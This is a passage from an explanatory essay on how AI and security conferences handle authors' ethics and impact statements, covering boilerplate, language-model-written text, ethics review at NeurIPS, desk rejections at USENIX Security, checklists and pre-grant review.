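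The wording of these statements is consistent with some caution among authors. Barnett and colleagues found that many statements in the well-known music papers defended the work in advance instead of discussing its harms. In six of the 13, the authors mainly wanted readers to know that they had acquired their data legally. Thaeprasit and colleagues noticed that authors often soften a limitation with what they put around it. When a limitation was followed by something other than another limitation, it was a plan for future work 40% of the time, compared with 33% if the same material had been in random order. Authors also mentioned strong results just before a limitation more often than expected by chance. Some of this is ordinary writing convention, since future work is a natural way to end a paragraph.

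Statements about the use of AI tools follow a similar pattern. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists which uses of AI most needed disclosing. The respondents ranked creating synthetic datasets first and polishing text near the bottom. But 96.5% of the disclosures in papers submitted to ICLR 2026 mentioned editing, and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Far more people use a chatbot to fix their grammar than to make a dataset, which could explain the difference, but authors may also be disclosing only harmless uses. The figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

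### An invented example of the incentives

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how time and risk combine. Suppose the voice researchers have six hours left before the deadline, and their paper has a 25% chance of acceptance.

They could paste in a formulaic statement and spend the six hours on another experiment, which raises their chance to 27%. Or they could spend the time testing a detector and writing candidly about the speakers. This leaves the chance at 25%, and their honesty creates a 4% risk that ethics reviewers will reject a paper that would otherwise have been accepted:

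Formulaic statement: 27%

Candid statement: 25% × 0.96 = 24%

Writing the candid statement lowers the researchers' chance of acceptance by three percentage points, two from the lost experiment and one from the risk. It would be as attractive as the boilerplate only if technical reviewers liked it enough to raise the chance from 25% to about 28%. If they ignore it, as most of the survey's respondents believed they did, the researchers do better with the boilerplate.

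A group with no problems to disclose would incur only the first loss, which is still two points for writing carefully. So even if a venue promised never to punish candour, most authors would still have a reason to write the formulaic version.

Three points is a small difference, and real authors don't decide what to say about ethics by calculating the payoff. The 29 groups who discussed ethical implications at ISMIR had no obvious reward for doing so and could have left the page out. Incentives this small probably matter most to people with no strong feelings either way.

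### Employers' interests

Companies have their own reasons to avoid admitting that their research could cause harm. Ashurst and colleagues found that 39% of the NeurIPS 2020 papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had at least one from Google. If a few large companies discouraged frank statements, they could considerably affect the conference's statements as a whole.

Opt-out rates don't show this. Papers with only industry authors opted out 7% of the time, compared with 11% for papers with only academic authors and 9% for mixed groups. The industry figure represents only eight papers, and industry researchers may simply do less theory. In any case, a company worried about its reputation would probably prefer a bland paragraph to a conspicuous "not applicable".

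Barnett and colleagues found that copyright came up in 45% of the ISMIR statements that discussed ethical implications, but in only two of the 13 statements from well-known music papers. Of the 25 well-known papers, 20 had at least one author from industry, and 16 had mostly industry authors. Barnett and colleagues suggest that companies may leave copyright out because they are wary of even acknowledging possible infringement.

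The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the two groups wrote statements at different rates. Among all papers, with or without a statement, 13 of 133 at ISMIR (10%) and two of the 25 well-known ones (8%) mentioned copyright. But all 25 well-known papers were about models that generate music, where copyright matters, while many ISMIR papers only analyse music. The well-known papers should therefore have mentioned copyright much more often, and they did not, so the suspicion is reasonable. A comparison of industry and university papers on the same kind of model would give stronger evidence.

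Limitations sections show one modest difference between corporate and other papers. Thaeprasit and colleagues found that 57% of papers written entirely at large companies mentioned a limit on the scope of the study, compared with 64% of papers with no large company involved. Corporate caution could explain this, but large companies can also afford to test bigger models, which could leave them with fewer limits of scope to report.

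### Language models

One of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents predicted in 2020 that the statements would "become pro forma with time", because authors could look at earlier papers for inspiration. Authors no longer need earlier papers for this, because a language model can in seconds write a plausible paragraph about bias and misuse in good English.

Writing in a second language may be one reason some statements are short. In 2020, NeurIPS statements by authors who all worked in the US averaged 182 words, compared with 135 for those who all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues mention differences in how the two countries approach AI ethics, but also point out that it is easier to write at length in one's own language. A language model removes most of that difficulty, and *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025)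 found that the researchers who gain most from this help are taking it up fastest.

The same study estimated what share of a paper's sentences came from AI. The share was much lower in methods and results sections than in introductions and discussions, probably because methods and results have to match what the authors did. The study did not measure ethics statements separately. A general ethics statement resembles a discussion, since nothing in the experiments constrains it. A statement that gives the number of speakers and the detector's error rate is closer to a methods section.

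Mohapatra and Pruthi examined 12,577 statements about AI use from ICLR 2026 and found the same three-paragraph text, word for word, in 95 submissions that had no authors in common. A detection program flagged the text as AI-generated. Models usually vary their wording, so it seems likelier that most of the authors copied the text from somewhere than that each generated it separately.

The 95 submissions are less than 1% of the disclosures, but a search for identical text misses copies that change even one word per sentence. The shared text may also be true in all 95 cases. It states that the authors used a language model to polish their writing and not to develop their ideas, which is true of many papers.

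Authors wrote plenty of boilerplate in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so language models cannot be its original cause. Nor have the models led authors to write more. The median limitations section at ACL was 138 words in 2023 and 139 in 2025, although by then anyone could have generated a full page for free. Authors seem to have intended to write only a paragraph all along, and the models have mostly made it quicker to produce. If so, authors may now spend even less time on their statements than in 2020, when they usually spent less than two hours.

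A model can also critique what authors write. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) describes an assistant that NeurIPS tried in 2024 to give authors feedback on their checklist answers. One group of 155 comments were suggestions to address ethical, social and environmental effects, and other comments were requests for more detailed justifications. An author could use such comments to find a problem worth investigating, or could ask another model to write an answer that would pass the assistant's review.

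## Review, penalties and alternatives

Organisers who want fewer formulaic statements can ask experts to examine the riskier papers, reject papers that lack a statement, replace prose with a checklist, or move the exercise earlier in the research. Venues have tried some of these remedies and only discussed others, and none seems to have been tested in a randomised trial.

| Remedy | Has anyone tried it? |
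|---|---|
| Ethics review of submitted papers | Yes, at NeurIPS since 2020 and at many other venues |
| Compulsory section, with desk rejection | Yes, at USENIX Security in 2025 and 2026 |
| Checklist | Yes, at NeurIPS since 2021 and ACL conferences since 2022 |
| Review before researchers receive a grant | Yes, at Stanford University |
| Outside ethicists on a review committee | Yes, at USENIX Security in 2025 |
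| Shared collection of policies and examples | Only just begun, in computer security |
| Badge or award for good statements | No |
| Earlier deadline for the statement | No |

### How a flagged paper moves through NeurIPS

Suppose the paper on the invented face dataset goes to NeurIPS in 2026. The review form has a list of boxes for ethical concerns. Reviewers tick the first box if they see no problem or only a very minor one, and the second if they are sure of a major problem, which they then explain in the review. Reviewers who want an expert's opinion choose from eight further boxes. For this paper, they would probably tick "Data privacy, copyright, and consent" and "Human rights (including surveillance)".

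NeurIPS asks reviewers to request expert review only if the suspected problem would justify rejection, so a dull or evasive statement would not normally be enough. Reviewers who request it should not also lower the paper's score before the experts have looked. Area chairs can flag papers too, and NeurIPS asks them to make sure someone has flagged every questionable paper.

The ethics reviewers then join the discussion of the paper. The authors can read and reply to the reviewers' comments, but cannot upload a new version at this stage. The creators of the face dataset could therefore promise to remove the names or restrict downloads, but nobody would see the revised paper yet.

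Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS advise on papers but cannot reject them. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider the ethics reviewers' comments along with everything else, and in extreme cases the programme chairs may reject a paper on ethical grounds, regardless of its scientific quality.

Oddly, an ordinary reviewer may have more direct influence on the outcome than a specialist, because any reviewer can give a paper the lowest score on the NeurIPS scale for "unaddressed ethical considerations". The organisers could reply that an ethicist with a veto might block a paper because of a technical misunderstanding, whereas an area chair hears from both sides. That seems right for borderline cases, but an area chair who finds the ethics comments tiresome can give them very little weight.

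NeurIPS doesn't want reviewers to consult experts about clear problems. One of its examples is a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, which plainly violates the code. The other is a paper whose authors fail to discuss the "dual-use implications" of their method, meaning its potential harmful uses as well as its useful ones. Whether to ask for a revision or reject the paper is then discretionary.

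The second example helps explain why authors write boilerplate. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm. If reviewers followed both instructions, the voice researchers would be safer mentioning telephone fraud than leaving it out. But a single stock sentence about malicious actors would probably satisfy most reviewers.

ICML also sends flagged papers to ethics reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML had 56 ethics reviewers for 24,661 submissions in 2026, or one for every 440 papers. A group of that size can examine exceptional cases but cannot do much about thousands of bland impact statements.

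### What ethics reviewers asked for in 2021

Liu and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what ethics reviewers do. They read the public reviews from NeurIPS 2021 and a random sample of 231 impact statements from that year's papers.

The researchers examined whether authors thought they could do anything about a harm, and whom they held responsible for it. Authors often placed the responsibility on others. In 33 statements (14%) they wrote about malicious users, and in 41 (18%) they warned about people applying the method in the wrong setting. Some told practitioners to take care, without explaining how. Others argued that their paper's problems were common to its whole subfield, or left the matter to future work.

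Only 26 statements (11%) proposed a way to reduce a harm, and only five (2%) described something the authors had already done to reduce one. One of these five groups was worried about the electricity needed to train large models and pointed to its own faster algorithm. It may well save energy, but the group would presumably have developed it anyway.

Authors may have good reason to leave a decision to practitioners, since a hospital knows which patients it treats and the inventor of a general method doesn't. Liu and colleagues make the more useful criticism that authors who think mainly about malicious users overlook well-meaning ones. For example, a rural hospital might run the lung-cancer model on scans from an old machine. A clear account of the model's error rates might help that hospital's patients, but restricting access to the code would not.

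The 96 public ethics reviews covered 50 papers. About 70% of them raised substantive questions, such as whether a method could increase discrimination or surveillance, or whether a dataset was acceptable. Another 22% dealt with breaches of conference policy, including missing details about approval. In a paper that used data from monkeys, for example, the authors had written that the data complied with a protocol approved by the local authorities. An ethics reviewer said this was not enough and asked for more detail. So a reviewer can challenge a stock assurance, at least once somebody has flagged the paper.

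Ethics reviewers asked authors to add something in 64 of the 96 reviews and to remove something in only six, though the removals could be more consequential. One reviewer recommended dropping experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another told authors to stop using 80 Million Tiny Images, a photograph dataset that its creators had withdrawn. The authors agreed to switch datasets and explained that they had chosen this one because an earlier paper had used it.

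Authors replied to 56 of the reviews, and every reply showed some willingness to accept the suggestions. But the authors were waiting for a decision on their paper, so they had every reason to be agreeable. NeurIPS checked whether they had followed the advice only when it made acceptance conditional on the changes, which was rare. The replies are therefore weak evidence that authors did what they promised. In the later study by Nishi and colleagues, most authors who resubmitted a flagged paper had left the methods in question unchanged.

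The public reviews are also a skewed sample. Another 215 papers went through ethics review and were rejected, and their reviews remained private. Liu and colleagues could therefore read the reviews for only about 19% of the papers:

50 ÷ (50 + 215) ≈ 19%

Any paper that NeurIPS rejected for its ethics is likely to be among the other papers, though many of those probably failed for technical reasons.

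In 86 of the 96 cases, either the ethics reviewer discussed at least one concern that the ordinary reviewers had flagged, or the ordinary reviewers had not specified any. Communication between the two groups was evidently good. The main weakness of the system is that it relies on ordinary reviewers and area chairs to notice problems, so any problem they all miss never reaches an expert.

### Ethics committees in computer security

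Security researchers have had to face this problem more often than most, since they study attacks, stolen data and other people's systems. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) examines how the four leading security conferences deal with ethics: USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

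The researchers read 99 calls for papers for conferences between 1998 and 2025, 12 messages from programme chairs and 37 review forms. They then interviewed 20 people for about 70 minutes each. Ten were senior researchers who had chaired a programme committee, an ethics committee or a track, and ten were junior researchers, most of them doctoral students.

USENIX Security was the first of the four to mention research ethics in a call for papers, with one sentence in 2013. IEEE and USENIX set up ethics committees in 2022, partly because of a scandal the year before. University of Minnesota researchers had deliberately sent flawed code to the developers of the open-source operating system Linux without asking their consent, and the IEEE conference had accepted the resulting paper.

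The committees work much like ethics review at NeurIPS. One or two members read each flagged paper, ask the authors questions through the submission system and make a recommendation. The programme chairs then decide. At CCS, the subject-track chairs handle ethical questions instead.

Interviewees generally agreed that conferences need the right to reject unethical work. One former chair argued that without any rejections, people inclined to act unethically would have no incentive to stop. But interviewees wanted rejection to be a last resort, after authors had a chance to explain. Authors can still send a missing warning to a software company during the review period, but they cannot undo poor treatment of participants.

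Rejection also doesn't always prevent publication. One interviewee had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and then appear at another. Conferences have sometimes accepted a controversial paper with a public note on its first page, as SIGCOMM did with the censorship study in 2015. Some interviewees liked this openness, while others thought it set a bad precedent, and one pointed out that the online preprint usually lacks the note.

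One participant suggested that ethics committees also read a random sample of unflagged papers to catch problems that technical reviewers miss. This would take little effort to try. If a conference sampled 100 unflagged papers and found serious problems in five, it would have its first rough estimate of how many it was missing. Hantke and colleagues recommend sampling if reviewing every paper is impossible.

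In 2025, USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee and paired them with technical members. Two interviewees described this as effective. Others expected outside experts to struggle with the technical material, which is presumably why USENIX used pairs.

### Desk rejection at USENIX Security

The same conference ran the largest experiment with penalties. USENIX required every 2025 submission to include an ethics section, either in the main text or on an extra page. It rejected more than 20% of the papers in the first of the year's two submission cycles, and Hantke and colleagues report that missing ethics sections were the main cause.

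Many authors had not expected the rule, and its wording may have contributed. In the list of main changes in its August 2024 call, USENIX (2024) mentioned an "Extra page to discuss ethics considerations", and an author who skimmed only that list could easily have thought the section was optional. In a later version of the list, USENIX wrote that the page was for "mandatory discussion".

Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes more exact figures from the programme chairs. They rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking the submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If those 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions and the second had more than 1,160. The rejection rate in the second cycle was then about 9% at most:

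105 ÷ 1,160 ≈ 9%

The rate fell by more than half after authors heard about the rejections. The figures cover every kind of rule-breaking, so they can't show exactly how many authors forgot the ethics section. They suggest that authors quickly learn to include one when there is a penalty for leaving it out, as they did when the limitations section became compulsory in language processing.

A penalty for leaving the section out gives authors no reason to write it well. For 2026 the organisers tried to address quality too. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2025) called for an appendix of up to one page that analysed the effects on everyone with a stake in the research, or justified a different approach. The chairs could desk-reject a paper if this appendix was missing, inadequate or not headed "Ethical Considerations".

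Organisers end up checking for the heading because that takes a second, while judging whether the statement is adequate means reading it. At three minutes per paper, reviewing the statements in 2,385 submissions would take about 119 hours, and the chairs would still have to defend their verdicts to angry authors.

In its call for the 2027 conference, whose first deadline was in August 2026, USENIX made the previously required ethics appendix optional but "strongly encouraged". Reviewers must still evaluate the ethics of every submission, and the conference can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. Authors whose discussion is inadequate may have to provide more information.

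The organisers do not explain the change in the call, but they write that established research approaches should need only limited ethical analysis, and that authors and reviewers should save substantial effort for new or serious risks. They still require an appendix on open science, so they have evidently not given up on required appendices altogether. One drawback is that reviewers need not read optional appendices, which the ethics appendix now appears to be.

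### Reflection and copying

Hantke and colleagues conducted their interviews between April 2025 and January 2026, while the requirement was in force. They asked people what ethics rules were for and sorted the answers into four sets of goals:

- protecting people outside the research community from harm
- building shared norms and awareness within the community
- guiding individual authors and reviewers
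- protecting the reputation of the field, and sometimes its organisers from legal trouble

Eighteen of the 20 interviewees mentioned goals for the community or its members. The other two were also sceptical of going beyond the existing procedures. This difference explains much of the argument over compulsory sections. People who only want to stop harmful studies can concentrate on the few risky papers, while those who want the whole field to think about ethics have a reason to ask everybody for one.

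More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One reported thinking more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses those reflections as a starting point for later papers. One interviewee observed that the most serious problems come in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them. This is probably the best argument for a compulsory section, because an optional one relies on those authors to notice that they need it.

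Two junior researchers admitted that they had copied text from other papers or used a language model to write their ethics statements. Copying meant repeating the same words "again again again". A senior researcher thought such behaviour was a passing phase that reviewers could correct with comments. Another compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones.

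One programme chair said of the rule, "Almost anyone I've talked to hates it," mainly because of the desk rejections. Six interviewees thought that some work, such as cryptography or the analysis of code on the researchers' own computers, did not need a detailed discussion. USENIX replied that ethics should play some part in every paper at a conference devoted to applications. Defenders added that researchers whose work was harmless could explain why in a sentence or two. That is a fair reply to complaints about effort, but it also means that many sections will be close to boilerplate.

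Half of the interviewees complained that the guidelines changed every year, so authors had to keep rewriting their sections. USENIX probably made this worse by moving from a compulsory section in 2025 to a more closely specified appendix in 2026 and a voluntary one for 2027. One senior researcher said that every programme chair wants to run a few experiments, and that conferences run too many without evaluating them.

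Twenty interviews cannot establish how many authors reflect on the ethics of their work and how many copy text. People who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part, and they may have felt some pressure to say that the requirement had helped them. The admissions of copying are more convincing in one respect, because interviewees gain nothing by making them. Both reports may well be accurate, since an author who thinks hard about their first required ethics statement could easily paste most of it into their fourth.

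A ban on copied or machine-written statements would be difficult to enforce. ICML 2026 prohibited some reviewers from using language models at all, and it desk-rejected submissions by reviewers it found breaking its rules on models. In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway. Authors who broke a ban would be even less likely to be caught, because a model's statement about misuse looks much like one written by a tired researcher.

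Hantke and colleagues still recommend compulsory sections, with clearly defined exceptions. They suggest that authors work through four questions from the 2026 USENIX guidelines: who the research affects, how it affects them, what the researchers did to reduce harm, and why they decided to go ahead. Authors could then certify that their paper needs no further discussion. Those who don't realise that ethics applies to them might exempt themselves wrongly, but only after listing the people affected. The recommendation appeared at CCS in November 2026, three months after the first deadline under USENIX's voluntary rule.

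### Checklists and prose

Several interviewees wanted the security conferences to adopt a checklist like the one at NeurIPS, with standard questions and some open fields. Authors would then know exactly what the venue expects, so fewer would have a paper rejected over a formality. Some careless errors would also be easier to catch than in prose. Jinnath and Zhao, for example, found contradictions in about 6% of EMNLP checklists, which a submission system could detect and return to the author within seconds.

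The main objection to a checklist is that authors may tick boxes and write nothing else. After NeurIPS replaced its compulsory section with a checklist, only about a third of papers discussed societal impact, though the new page limit was probably part of the reason. Discussions in the main text were also shorter than the year before, with a median of 113 words.

This loss may be smaller than it looks, because many of the missing discussions would have been opt-outs or stock paragraphs about better algorithms, and readers lose nothing without those. But nobody seems to have compared the quality of the 2020 and 2021 statements, so it isn't clear whether the checklist removed mainly the empty ones.

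The wording of a checklist can also leave authors with nothing to report. In 2026 USENIX had authors attest, when they registered a paper, that they had considered its ethics and believed they had done the research ethically. Almost any author can agree to that, honestly or not, so readers learn nothing about the study from it. The attestation may still help the organisers, who can more easily punish a false declaration than an omission.

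In interviews, Hantke and colleagues asked security researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, several ways for reviewers to report ethical concerns. For comments to authors, free text averaged 4.35 and ready-made categories 3.15. A numerical ethics score was rated lowest, at 2.55. Interviewees thought categories were a helpful prompt but could not cover problems specific to one paper.

A checklist can collect the facts that organisers want from every author, but authors need prose to describe a consequence that nobody would have thought to list in advance.

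### Review before the research starts

These remedies all apply after the study is over, so they cannot change how researchers collected their data. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to intervene sooner at Stanford University, where applicants to a large AI grant programme had to complete an ethics review before they could receive the money.

The applicants first wrote a statement about the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the wider world, and committed to ways of reducing them. A panel of academics from several disciplines then read the statement and worked with the applicants to improve it. The panel therefore reviewed the part of research ethics that American institutional review boards may not consider.

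Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the first year with surveys and interviews. All the researchers who responded were willing to submit future projects to the panel, and 58% felt the process had influenced the design of their research. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data.

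The 58% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 77%. It also reflects the researchers' own impressions, and there was no comparison group that received grants without the review. Even so, it is more encouraging than a longer or better-written statement would be, because a changed design can prevent a harm that a statement would only describe. If the voice researchers had faced such a panel, they would have had to explain, before downloading any podcasts, how they planned to ask speakers for permission.

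The obvious objection is the amount of work this review takes. A university can assemble a panel for one grant programme, but nobody could discuss every ICML paper with its authors. The review also misses projects that don't depend on a participating grant, including most work inside companies. A funder could reply that it doesn't have to cover every project and already pays people to read each proposal closely.

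Security researchers disagreed about whether conferences could offer something similar. Three junior interviewees told Hantke and colleagues that they would like to consult an ethics committee about an idea before starting work. At least four senior ones thought there were too few people to provide this. Two senior researchers recalled a service that answered authors' ethics questions but closed because hardly anyone used it. One explanation was that the people with the most troubling projects had not thought about ethics enough to ask.

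That failure is a good argument for Stanford's approach of tying the review to funding, since applicants could not skip it. Other researchers have proposed that scientists register their plans before a study, as many do in medicine, or that institutions share review boards that have the necessary technical expertise. Hantke and colleagues describe both ideas but report no trial of either in security research.

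### Examples, awards and earlier deadlines

Some proposals directly target the lack of reward for a good statement. Doupé reports that of 21 security programme committee members interviewed, 19 named novelty as a criterion for judging papers and nine named correctness. Authors who know this will spend their remaining time on the paper's novelty rather than the ethics statement. One committee member also said that low acceptance rates can tempt reviewers to look for reasons to reject, which makes a candid statement seem even less wise.

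Hantke and colleagues asked their 20 interviewees to rate seven possible reforms from 1 to 5:

| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Educational material for particular research methods | 4.60 |
| Outside ethics experts on committees | 4.60 |
| Mentors for new committee members | 4.25 |
| Ethics training for reviewers | 4.10 |
| One ethics committee for all four conferences | 4.00 |
| A written summary of the ethics discussion of each paper | 3.90 |
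| A badge for "profound ethical considerations" | 2.45 |

These ratings measure popularity, and the researchers had told interviewees to ignore whether a proposal was practical. When people discussed practicalities, they often worried about demands on the time of reviewers, who are already overworked.

The badge was the only proposal that would have rewarded authors directly, and by far the least popular. Conferences already award badges to papers whose code others have managed to run, but interviewees thought ethics was too subjective for a similar test. They also thought a badge would be unfair, because a study of abuse victims offers far more opportunity for careful ethical work than a cryptographic proof. And if good ethics is a minimum standard, every accepted paper should have the badge.

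Two interviewees preferred an award for a few outstanding ethics sections. An award would avoid some of these difficulties, since the judges would not have to decide whether every paper's section was good enough. It would probably do little to motivate the average author, whose chance of winning would be about 0.2% with five prizes and 2,385 submissions. The award would be more useful as a source of examples for other people.

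Interviewees strongly wanted examples. Several asked for real studies instead of abstract scenarios, and one suggested a database linking such studies to particular ethical policies. Hantke and colleagues have opened a public wiki that contains existing policies and lets researchers discuss new ones.

Examples can make copying easier, and the two junior researchers had found their text in other people's papers. Hantke and colleagues also support publishing anonymised decisions to reject papers on ethical grounds. Authors would find little in a rejection to copy, but they could learn what a committee considers unacceptable. Small communities would need to take care, since a description of an unusual experiment may identify the people who ran it.

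Better guidance will not help authors who don't read it. One junior interviewee said, "I would not go through the education material before the ethics section." This suggests putting a short example in the document template, beside the space where the author writes the statement.

The earlier deadline that Barnett and colleagues suggest might also change when authors think about ethics. USENIX came close to this in 2026, when it required authors to attest at registration, a week before the full paper was due, that their submission had an ethics appendix. But authors did not have to submit the appendix at that point, so they could attest to it before writing it.

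With fairly little effort, a conference could test whether the earlier deadline helps by asking a random half of its authors to submit the statement with the abstract. Readers who don't know which half a paper belongs to would then judge how specific the statements are. Kim and colleagues have already shown that a large conference can run this kind of trial. They randomly assigned some ICML papers and reviewers to different rules on language models and found almost no effect on which papers ICML accepted.
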